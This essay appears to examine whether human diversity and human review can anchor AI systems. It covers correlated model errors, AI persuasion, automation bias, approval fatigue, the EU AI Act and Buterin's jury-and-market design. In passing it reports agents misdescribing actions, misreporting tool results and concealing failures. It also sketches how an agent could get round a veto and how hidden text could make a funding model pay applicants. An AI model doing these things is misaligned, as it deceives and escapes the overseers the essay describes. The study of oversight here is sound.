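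Adding even a few people to a panel of models could be well worthwhile. A hundred models whose errors correlate at 0.77 are equivalent to 1.3 independent judges. One person who is as accurate as each model, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would raise the total to 2.3 if her answer got enough weight. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the similar point that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. But if the person's errors also correlated with the models' at 0.77, she would add no more than another model would.

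According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), an operator can clone AI agents and spread a few near-duplicates across a network, which reduces its diversity without anyone noticing. Nobody can clone people this way, though one person can open many accounts.

### Three models and a crowd of forecasters

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which Theodor Spiro published in May 2026. He took 568 yes-or-no questions that had been settled between 2019 and 2025 from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each question, and calculated the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A model that gave a 70 per cent chance to something that never happened therefore had an error of 0.7.

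The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlations for the other two pairs were 0.75 and 0.74. The models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro recalculated without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation was then 0.78. Spiro says the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but that is the maximum for any number of models. For three, the formula gives 1.2.

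All three models are several generations old. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because Spiro took the human range of 0.1 to 0.3 from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues rather than measuring it on the same questions. His way of counting errors makes any two sensible forecasters look alike. If two people both give a 50 per cent chance of heads before every coin toss, their errors will be identical each time, although neither has made a mistake. Good human forecasters would share this unavoidable part of the error, so their correlation on the Metaculus questions could be well above 0.3, and the gap between people and models may be much narrower than the two figures suggest.

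The human crowd was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 for Claude, the best of the models. (Answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.) But the crowd's forecast combined forecasts from at least 20 people who could follow the news, while each model had only the question and some background. A fairer test would compare the models with individual people who had the same information.

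Spiro also sorted the questions by topic to see where people and models overestimated the chance of a yes. On questions settled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people overestimated the probability of technological events by 0.250 on average, and the models by 0.249. Across five topics, the correlation between people's average errors and the models' was 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from human writing.

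If he is right, people are a poor check on those biases, since they would approve the same overoptimistic technology forecasts as the model. But the correlation is based on only five topics and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. On questions settled after ChatGPT's release it was −0.28, but there were only 60 of these questions, and Spiro could not rule out that the change was due to chance. People and models could also have the same average bias on a topic while making different mistakes on individual questions.

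### Learning what others think

People who start out independent may not stay that way once they hear other opinions. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, had 144 people answer factual questions, and some could revise their answers after learning what others had said. Even this mild influence made the answers less diverse and people more confident, without making the crowd or the individuals more accurate. It also left the truth closer to the edge of the range of answers.

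Suppose each of the three people guessing the number of sweets in the jar moves halfway towards the average of 105. Their guesses become 92.5, 107.5 and 115, which still average 105. The crowd's estimate is just as accurate, and the individual guesses are closer to the truth on average. But diversity has fallen from 350 to 87.5, so an outsider who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust the answer too much. After a few more rounds, everyone might be between 103 and 107, with the true number outside that range. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger, in which a group seems to agree on a value that is far from the truth.

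Consulting an assistant is different, because its answer comes from outside the crowd. If the same three people each move halfway towards an assistant that answers 130, their guesses average 117.5, and the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to about 306. If the assistant had answered 101, the crowd's average would have improved to 103. In both cases the crowd's answer takes on half of the assistant's error, and adding more people who consult the same assistant doesn't reduce that share.

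Talking to others does not always make a crowd less accurate. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that some earlier studies found large benefits, while others found herding. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small groups of language models discussed questions and reached a consensus. Combining the groups' answers was more accurate than combining many more independent answers from the same models. Researchers had already found the same with people. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that discussion improves accuracy when the models are different, but not when they are copies of one model.

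People can argue with each other and still be a useful anchor if they bring different information and ideas to the discussion. The bigger danger is that they all ask the same AI assistant beforehand.

### Sameness in writing and opinion

People write in very different ways when left to themselves. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a comparison in which each additional AI text contributed less new content to a collection than each additional human text did, even when researchers tried to make the models more varied.

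AI help seems to reduce this variety. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique without ChatGPT, but with it 94 per cent overlapped with others, and nine people separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another experiment the paper describes, ChatGPT made the group's ideas more alike, but each person's own ideas were about as varied as with a different tool, so users can't detect the loss by looking at their own work.

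The change may go beyond names for toys. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper whose title reports that AI suggestions push writing towards Western styles and weaken cultural nuances. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), assistants with a built-in bias can change the opinions people express in a text and the attitudes they hold afterwards. Youngblood and colleagues also describe a program that learned from human judgements that leaned one way 53 per cent of the time. The program's own judgements leaned that way 65 per cent of the time. New participants who worked with it drifted from 50 to 61 per cent, while a chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias.

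Most of the creative experiments pool the work of people who used the same assistant separately, so they don't show what happens when those people read and criticise each other. People who write similarly may also still judge differently. Two people might both let an assistant polish their letters and still vote for opposing parties. People can also become more alike without AI. Youngblood and colleagues point out that opening moves in the board game Go were most varied in the early 1980s and had become less varied long before a computer could beat the best players.

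#### How far AI can move opinions

Persuasion is closer to the influence that would worry Buterin. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had.

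AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote, because it did no better than debaters who had practised against it when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which claims were false.

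In September 2026 the researchers collected new ratings from 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after the conversations. In this group, the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

These results show how far an AI can push someone in an assigned direction, not whether it makes people think alike. If two rival campaigns each used an AI, their effects might cancel out. But if one vendor's model argued the same case to everyone, opinions would shift in the same direction and probably move closer together. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people initially fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 among those initially fairly favourable, though the second group had less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind the models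 could gain influence just by deciding which positions a model will argue for.

A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one conversation of about 14 minutes is small. People who talk to an assistant every day might be pushed this way many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects add up or fade as the first one did.

#### A null result on Metaculus

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tests whether AI has already changed people's forecasts. Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release and compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the answers the models later gave (a correlation of 0.20). But it had also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, he found no clear sign of AI influence. The forecasts hadn't become less varied either.

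The test was too weak to offer much reassurance. Spiro calculated that it had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated, and that a good chance would require about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and have reason to distrust an assistant that is less accurate than they are. The second forecast came only a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few people could have been in the habit of consulting it. The result is consistent with people remaining independent during their first months of contact with AI, but it doesn't cover the years since.

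### Groups of people and AI agents

Two experiments from September 2026 put people and AI agents in the same group, with opposite results. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used a game in which players repeatedly choose between two identical roads. A journey takes 20 minutes on an almost empty road, 100 minutes if everyone chooses the same road, and 60 minutes if the players split evenly.

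Every round, the players read a message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. In some versions, the message also warned that many drivers would see it and switch. Without the warning, fifty agents running a small GPT model had an average travel time of 64 minutes. With the warning, about 96 per cent of them avoided the recommended road and the average rose to 95 minutes, even though an agent on the crowded road could have saved over an hour by switching.

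Six groups of 20 people who got the same warning stayed close to an even split and averaged 62 minutes. Some people usually followed the tip, others usually avoided it, and most kept to their habit throughout the game. Buterin's argument depends on this kind of stable variety among people, though Ezaki and colleagues caution that they can't prove it caused the near-even split.

In 24 mixed groups, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, which shortened trips for everyone, especially the people. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged about 44 minutes and the agents 80. The whole group averaged 71 minutes, compared with about 96 for a group of only agents.

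However, the people in these groups became more like each other. Of the 40 people who played alongside 15 agents, 30 followed the tip at least nine times out of ten, compared with 9 of the 120 people in groups without agents. They lost most of their variety but still behaved differently from the agents, as the situation required. This was easy to learn because the game showed players how long each journey took and paid them for short ones, but few real decisions give such quick feedback. The agents' behaviour also depended on the model. Agents from Anthropic and Google also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but they didn't get stuck on one road.

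In the second experiment, people's descriptions became more like the machines'. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 describe the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, random pairs wrote their descriptions separately, then saw each other's and earned more the more similar the descriptions were.

| AI agents among 24 players | Agreement at the end, compared with people only |
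|---|---|
| 3 | 8 per cent stronger |
| 8 | 23 per cent weaker |
| 12 | 15 per cent weaker |
| 18 | 4 per cent stronger |

With three agents, the group settled on the people's kind of description, which involved a sitting rabbit. With eight or twelve, the people and the agents favoured different descriptions. With eighteen, the group again agreed strongly, but on the kind of description the agents had used from the beginning, which listed triangles and squares. The agents had started out more alike than the people and changed their descriptions less, so people who wanted to match their partners had to adopt the agents' descriptions. The people in the group with eighteen agents were also less satisfied with the description they ended up using.

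The experiment was small. The participant numbers imply that each mixture of people and agents was tested with one group, and the group with 18 agents had only six people. The agents all ran the same Qwen model, and when Chen and colleagues replaced it with a weaker version, the agents had less influence.

The payments probably explain much of the contrast between the two experiments. People learned to do the opposite of the agents when they earned more by avoiding the crowd, and to copy them when they earned more by matching. An employee whose manager compares her reports with an AI's also gains by matching. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* links personal rewards to conformity in groups more generally. Human variety may therefore last only where institutions don't punish people for disagreeing with AI.

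Two experiments also suggest that people add variety to groups of AI agents. Youngblood and colleagues describe one by Shiiku and colleagues (2026), in which people and AI agents rewrote stories and passed them on. AI-only networks produced the most varied stories at first, but mixed networks overtook them after several rounds. The AI agents discarded much of each story they received, while people kept its characters and main thread. In the second experiment, by Li and colleagues (2026), AI models working without people settled on a single strategy in 99 per cent of rounds, while mixed groups kept more variation.

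These two results support the anchor argument more directly than anything else here, because they show people keeping a group of machines from becoming uniform. But the comparison is with AI-only groups, and a mixed group can be more varied than those even while the people in it gradually become less varied.

### Independent errors and independent interests

People can be independent in their errors or in their interests. Independent errors help them correct an AI's mistakes. To restrain the AI's owner, they must have something to lose if the owner abuses power, and they must not all depend on the owner for their income or safety. A panel of skilled forecasters checking a vendor's model would fail to restrain the vendor if they all worked for it.

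Having more people involved helps with restraint in a different way from averaging. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of ten officials, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With 50 officials it is over 99 per cent. If the officials all depend on the same superior for their jobs and do whatever the others do, the chance is still 10 per cent, however many there are.

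Most of the evidence that AI makes people more alike concerns their ideas and opinions, and that kind of similarity threatens error correction more than restraint. If a thousand households take advice from the same assistant, their views may converge, but each household still has its own home and bank account. Their interests would converge only if something tied them together, for example if the assistant's vendor paid them all or could cut off a service they all needed.

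The two kinds of independence aren't completely separate, though. A family can't refuse to go along with something harmful unless someone notices the harm. If every family asks the same assistant whether anything is wrong, they may all get the same mistaken answer, and then their separate interests won't protect them.

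## What a human in the loop can and cannot guarantee

People can keep AI systems distinct, or hold them back, only if human decisions change what the systems do. The most direct way to arrange this is to put a human in the loop. How well this protects people depends on what that person knows and how much attention she has left when the request for approval arrives.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

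*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have an action available that can avert the risk (causal power), know about the risk and that action (epistemic access), be able to decide on the action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

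Suppose a developer at an online shop uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer. The agent has to ask her before each action. It asks to delete a folder that it describes as temporary files, but the folder holds the only copy of last month's orders.

The developer has causal power if clicking "reject" keeps the folder safe. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options" that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. Her veto would be one if the agent could still write a script that empties the folder in a later step. For the veto to be real, something outside the agent has to enforce it, such as a computer setting that blocks deletions.

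For epistemic access, she needs some reason to suspect that the folder matters, but she doesn't need to understand how the model works. The request shows her a command and the agent's description of it, and here the description is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents invented tools, misreported what a tool had returned or concealed their failures. To be certain, she would have to open the folder herself.

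Self-control covers more than willpower. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person lacks it if she is drunk, badly short of sleep, or doing a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The developer might open the folder for her third request of the morning, but probably not for her nine-hundredth of the day.

Her intentions may also conflict, since she wants to protect the shop's data but has a feature to finish by Friday, and every rejection slows her down. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who has to prevent unfairness in hiring while inviting only the best candidates. They add that making people answer for their decisions could help or harm oversight. It might make the developer more careful, but if she had to file a report after every rejection, she might reject less often.

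The definition is nearly circular, because "sufficient" knowledge means whatever is enough to deal with the risk. It is more useful for finding out what has gone wrong, and therefore what would help. For example, an exhausted reviewer needs rest rather than a clearer request for approval, while a reviewer who can't look inside the folder needs access to it.

### The arithmetic of attention

A busy agent might ask for approval 2,000 times a day. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each request needs 5.6 hours, and has time to read each command but rarely to investigate it. At a minute each, the requests take 33 hours, which would require more than four people working eight-hour days without a break.

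In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people a milder version of this task. In four workshops, groups of computer scientists or psychologists had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every mark, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or working out where the AI tended to go wrong. The workshops examined how people experience such work and what would help them, not how many wrong marks they catch.

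The developer could review a sample instead. Reading 200 of the 2,000 requests at a minute each would take her 3 hours and 20 minutes. But if two of the 2,000 were dangerous, a random sample of that size would include at least one of them only 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²), and both about 1 per cent. Sampling works well for estimating how often an agent makes common mistakes, but it is unlikely to stop a rare one.

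If two actions in 2,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it still makes the right decision 99.9 per cent of the time. Her employer therefore can't tell from a high approval rate whether the agent is good or she has stopped checking.

### Misplaced trust, fatigue and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. People fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or they follow its advice despite evidence against it. The developer would make the second kind of error if she approved the deletion of a folder named "orders". Green cites a finding that London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they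 were.

This trust is partly reasonable. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they can slip into what psychologists call learned carelessness. For example, a developer may stop checking an agent's work after it has been right 1,998 times.

People also go wrong by rejecting good advice. Judges across the United States regularly depart from algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, and Green reports that this typically makes their decisions worse. They often override recommendations to release people, which has raised detention rates, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Reviewers have to disagree in the right cases, so urging them to disagree more often would not be enough.

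Green mentions one encouraging exception. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors of an algorithm that scored families for risk. They presumably knew things about the families that the score left out.

Approval fatigue has a different cause. Mitchell and colleagues say that users who have to keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The developer may distrust the agent and still click through its nine-hundredth request because she is worn out. Sending her fewer requests would relieve the fatigue but would not correct misplaced trust.

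In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a problem that develops more slowly. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises and the less she knows about what is going on, so she is least prepared to take over when the system fails. Green adds that organisations adopt algorithms because they predict better than the staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which can be harder than making them.

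After a year of approving an agent's work, the developer may have forgotten how the shop's database is structured, and a junior colleague who has used the agent since his first day may never have learned it.

#### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues summarise these mechanisms as "oversight degrades the overseer". Checking an agent requires alertness, critical judgement and knowledge of the field, and they argue that extended use of AI weakens all three. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Even experts rely on agents too much, especially slightly outside their own field, for example when programming in a new language. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

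This evidence supports a narrower claim than the slogan. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people whose job is to check the AI, and brain activity during essay writing is very different from the ability to spot a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues argue a position without reporting an experiment of their own, so they give no figure for how many bad actions a tired reviewer lets through or how quickly that number rises.

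They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. This is a real difference in workload, but it doesn't show that skills keep declining. Even a reviewer who never lost any skill couldn't handle 2,000 requests a day.

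Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which will make reviewers even less careful. This loop is still hypothetical, but it would be a serious problem for Buterin's argument, because the AI systems would be weakening the human review that is supposed to anchor them.

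### Errors that look like good work

More time and energy would not help a reviewer who has nothing to compare the AI's work with. In their July 2026 preprint on policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks argue that this is now common. They contrast general-purpose models with narrow tools, which do one defined task and have a known error rate. An officer who receives a risk score from a narrow tool decides whether it makes sense given what else he knows about the case, without checking the calculation.

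A general-purpose model can write a police officer's whole analysis for him. If it summarises a long witness interview and leaves out the point at which the witness changed her story, the summary can still read well. The officer can find the omission only by going through the interview, which is the work the model was supposed to save him. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces can't have both the promised automation and meaningful review of the results, and they call it incoherent to expect both.

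Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. Relins and Birks cite research showing that a language model's account of its reasoning often doesn't match what determined its answer. In the studies of earlier algorithms that Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of predictions, and sometimes increased their trust in wrong recommendations.

Checking is often quicker than doing the work, so "incoherent" is too strong. Comparing a quotation with its source takes seconds, even if finding the quotation took an hour. If the officer needs an hour to write a summary himself and 40 minutes to check the model's, he still saves 20 minutes. That is less than the vendor promised, and a force under commercial or budget pressure may skip the checking.

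Relins and Birks describe a 2025 study in which code that had passed its automated tests was often still unfit for use, even though software should be one of the easiest kinds of work to check, since a computer can run thousands of tests on new code. Their argument is most convincing for omissions, because nothing in the finished work shows what is missing.

### Who takes the blame

Green's second complaint is that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Green thinks the stricter rules also do harm, because they let agencies adopt a flawed algorithm on the assurance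 that a person will catch its mistakes.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court had doubts about COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates how likely defendants are to be arrested again, but let judges consider its scores in sentencing so long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, which is what worried the court.

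After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The chief has also admitted that the system is wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but the chief and the vendors had chosen to give them such an inaccurate tool.

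The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of those investigators a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to tell when such blame is fair. On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. If the developer had no realistic way of knowing what was in the folder, she is not to blame for approving its deletion, even if her name is in the log.

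People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A reviewer whose employer gives them no real choice may therefore take the blame for an accident without having felt responsible for preventing it.

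Green would replace this kind of review with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish its reasons, along with evidence that any human checks it proposes work. It could go ahead only after public review and approval. People would still make the decisions, but earlier and in greater numbers. That suits Buterin's purpose better than having one official sign off thousands of cases.

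Green's evidence is limited because it predates the spread of AI agents and mostly concerns predictive algorithms. It also mostly concerns whether overrides improve decisions on average. A reviewer who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if she stops one disaster a year, but an average over thousands of cases would hardly show that benefit.

### Making review work better

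One way to save human attention is to require it only for risky actions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose a three-level scheme much like Buterin's: the agent takes the least risky actions alone, a person confirms riskier ones, and the riskiest need independent verification. They insist that the power to authorise an action should sit outside the model that proposes it.

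Suppose the shop lets 1,900 of the 2,000 daily actions run unattended, and the developer spends one minute checking each of 95 others and 20 minutes checking each of the remaining five. The developer then needs 3 hours and 15 minutes a day, and a colleague who independently repeats the five long checks needs another hour and 40 minutes. This workload is manageable.

But this works only if the actions are sorted correctly. A deletion labelled "temporary files" could easily land among the 1,900. If the agent rates the risk of its own actions, it also determines which of them people see. Fixed rules, such as one that blocks any deletion without a backup, are safer, but they cover only the dangers somebody foresaw. Relins and Birks add that the risk of a piece of work depends on how it is later used. A routine summary of an incident report carries serious risk once a supervisor relies on it to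 decide whether to act on a concern about a child.

For some tasks, the AI's own uncertainty can help decide which cases need a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person picks one. This works for classifying scans or forms, but it is harder to see how to apply it to a coding agent, whose possible next actions are endless.

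Designers can also make the reviewer think before she decides. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that she record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state the assumption her approval rests on. They cite research suggesting that such steps reduce over-reliance, even though people like systems that include them less. Requiring these steps for all 2,000 requests would only add to the reviewer's fatigue, so they are best reserved for the few that matter most.

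#### Rotation and training

Breaks and shifts deal with fatigue most directly. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend moving people between assisted and unassisted work, and having them regularly do the task itself without AI. The developer might build one feature a month by hand. This takes longer than using the agent, so a firm that bought the agent to save time will be tempted to cut this practice first. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend separating roles, so that the person who approves a risky action gains nothing if it goes ahead.

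Training helps up to a point. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practising on a system's errors helps people recognise them later, but Green notes that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify what the machine does. Most of the measures Mitchell and colleagues list come from research on older automation and on people using AI for single decisions, and some are new proposals. Their combined effect on reviewers of coding agents is not yet known.

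#### Testing what reviewers catch

An employer can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Suppose the shop inserts 20 harmless imitations of dangerous requests over a month, and the developer catches 12 of them. That is 60 per cent, but with so few trials her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. If it is 60 per cent, and she catches each dangerous request independently, she will catch both of the day's two real ones only 36 per cent of the time.

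The shop learns far more from that than from her approval rate. If she misses several canaries in a row, the shop could give her a break or retrain her. It can also check whether she takes longer over more complex requests, since a reviewer who spends the same few seconds on every request has probably stopped reading them.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could also use for other purposes, such as performance reviews. It can also distort what it measures, because a reviewer under test may learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones. Someone at the company has to think of the planted errors first, so they can't measure how well a reviewer would do against an error that nobody there would recognise.

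*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight from what it calls systemic oversight, in which someone studies a system's behaviour over many tasks and then retrains or redesigns it. An engineer who reads a month of logs might notice that the agent has been deleting more and more files, a pattern that no single request would reveal. She would be too late to save last month's orders, but she might still prevent further losses.

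### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues set out five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

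- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Another article, 26(2), requires the organisations that use the system to give this task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

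None of the five items requires a person to approve every decision. A company might satisfy them with a human on the loop, who watches a screen and can press a stop button. The items also don't require many people or people with different interests, and Buterin's argument depends on both. The shop's coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

Sterz and colleagues find that the list matches their own conditions fairly well, except that it says little about whether the overseer wants to do the job properly. They object that the list mixes very concrete demands with very vague ones. It is easy to check that a system has a stop button, but unclear how anyone would establish that an overseer "properly" understands the system's limits. They also find it odd that the law singles out automation bias when exhaustion, low motivation and other biases matter too. Knowing about a bias doesn't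 remove it either, so reviewers who are warned about automation bias every day could still miss most errors.

The duty does not apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). Technical standards and court rulings will eventually have to settle what counts as effective.

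### What the arrangement can secure

A human in the loop can help even if she doesn't notice a problem herself. If the computer blocks each deletion until the developer approves it, a colleague who remembers what is in the folder can call her before she approves it. Because she has a veto, anyone who sees a problem can warn her, though this only helps if she is willing to listen.

A person who must approve each of an agent's actions also slows the agent down, even if she approves them without thinking. If each approval takes her ten seconds, the agent can take at most 2,880 actions in an eight-hour day, and none while she is asleep. Holding every deletion for 24 hours would add to this protection by giving other people a day to notice a mistake. Delay is harmful when the action is urgent, such as closing a security hole during an attack.

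| Aim | Can a human in the loop secure it? | Why, or on what condition |
|---|---|---|
| A veto at a defined point | Yes | Something outside the agent must block the action until she approves it |
| Delay | Yes | The action must wait by default, with no other route open to the agent |
| A named person who answers for the decision | Yes, though the blame may be unfair | She must have had the information, time and authority to refuse |
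| Detection of errors the reviewer cannot see | No | She needs information or skill from outside the agent's own account |
| Attention at volume | No | At a minute each, 2,000 actions take 33 hours |

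## Designs in which people set the goals and AI does the work

In February 2025, Buterin's essay "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel" proposed building institutions around the fact that most people can answer a few questions well but nobody can give 2,000 requests a day proper attention. People would supply perhaps a few hundred well-considered answers in all. AI systems would treat those answers as their goal and make the other decisions, possibly millions of them. This puts people over the loop, where they set goals and review results. Buterin also wanted many AI systems to compete for the work in an open market, under simple rules that rarely change.

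Buterin was trying to fix a familiar weakness of democratic bodies, including DAOs, which are organisations whose members vote through a blockchain. These bodies spread power so widely that each voter has little influence, and few study the question. Many don't vote, and others copy someone well known. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he later argued that the core weakness of DAOs and democracies is a shortage of attention, not ideology.

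### Why not put one AI in charge?

A much simpler design would write the members' wishes into a single model's instructions and give that model the organisation's bank account. Buterin expected this to work well enough for many purposes, but he objected to it for institutions that have to last and be trusted by people who disagree with each other. Such institutions need what he calls credible neutrality. Their rules should favour no particular people or outcomes, be open to inspection, be simple, and seldom change.

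A large language model meets none of the four requirements. Training gives it preferences that nobody chose or can reliably inspect, and its developers replace it every few months. But the rules of a market can meet all four requirements even if none of the traders do, so Buterin wanted AI systems to be players in a game with simple rules.

His second reason was security, a subject he returned to in a September 2025 post on X (Richardson, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*). If one known model hands out money, applicants will hide text in their applications that makes it pay them. With many competing models, a trick that works on one may not work on the rest, and whoever spots it can profit by correcting the result. This protection is weaker if the entrants build on the same few commercial models.

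He also objects more broadly to machine government. Traders Union quotes him as calling "AI becomes the government" a dystopian idea that produces "slop" while AI is weak and maximises the chance of doom once it is strong.

### Distilled human judgement, step by step

The essay's main design is distilled human judgement, in which a human jury answers a few questions and AI systems compete to predict its answers to all the rest. A foundation that wanted to divide its money among a million contributions to free software could use it like this:

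1. The foundation fixes the list of questions, here how much of the credit each contribution deserves.
2. A jury answers a small sample, perhaps 100 questions. Jurors can take their time and use AI tools for research. Since few people could say what percentage of the credit a contribution deserves, the foundation can ask them to compare two: which deserves more, and how many times more?
3. Anyone may submit a full list that answers every question. The entrants don't know which questions the jury will answer, so they have to take all of them seriously.
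4. A public formula scores each list by how well it fits the jury's answers.
5. The foundation adopts the mixture of lists that fits best, and pays each entrant according to the share of the mixture that came from their list.

The scoring formula compares ratios. If a juror thinks that B deserves three times as much as A, the penalty for a list is

(ln(B's share ÷ A's share) − ln 3)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. Two lists might fare as follows, with the remaining 0.4 of the credit going to other contributions in each case.

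| List | A's share | B's share | Ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.16 |
| List 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Equal mixture | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3 | 0 |

The logarithm makes the formula penalise overestimates and underestimates equally when they are off by the same factor. For example, a list with a ratio of 6 is too high by a factor of two and one with a ratio of 1.5 is too low by a factor of two, so both get a penalty of 0.48.

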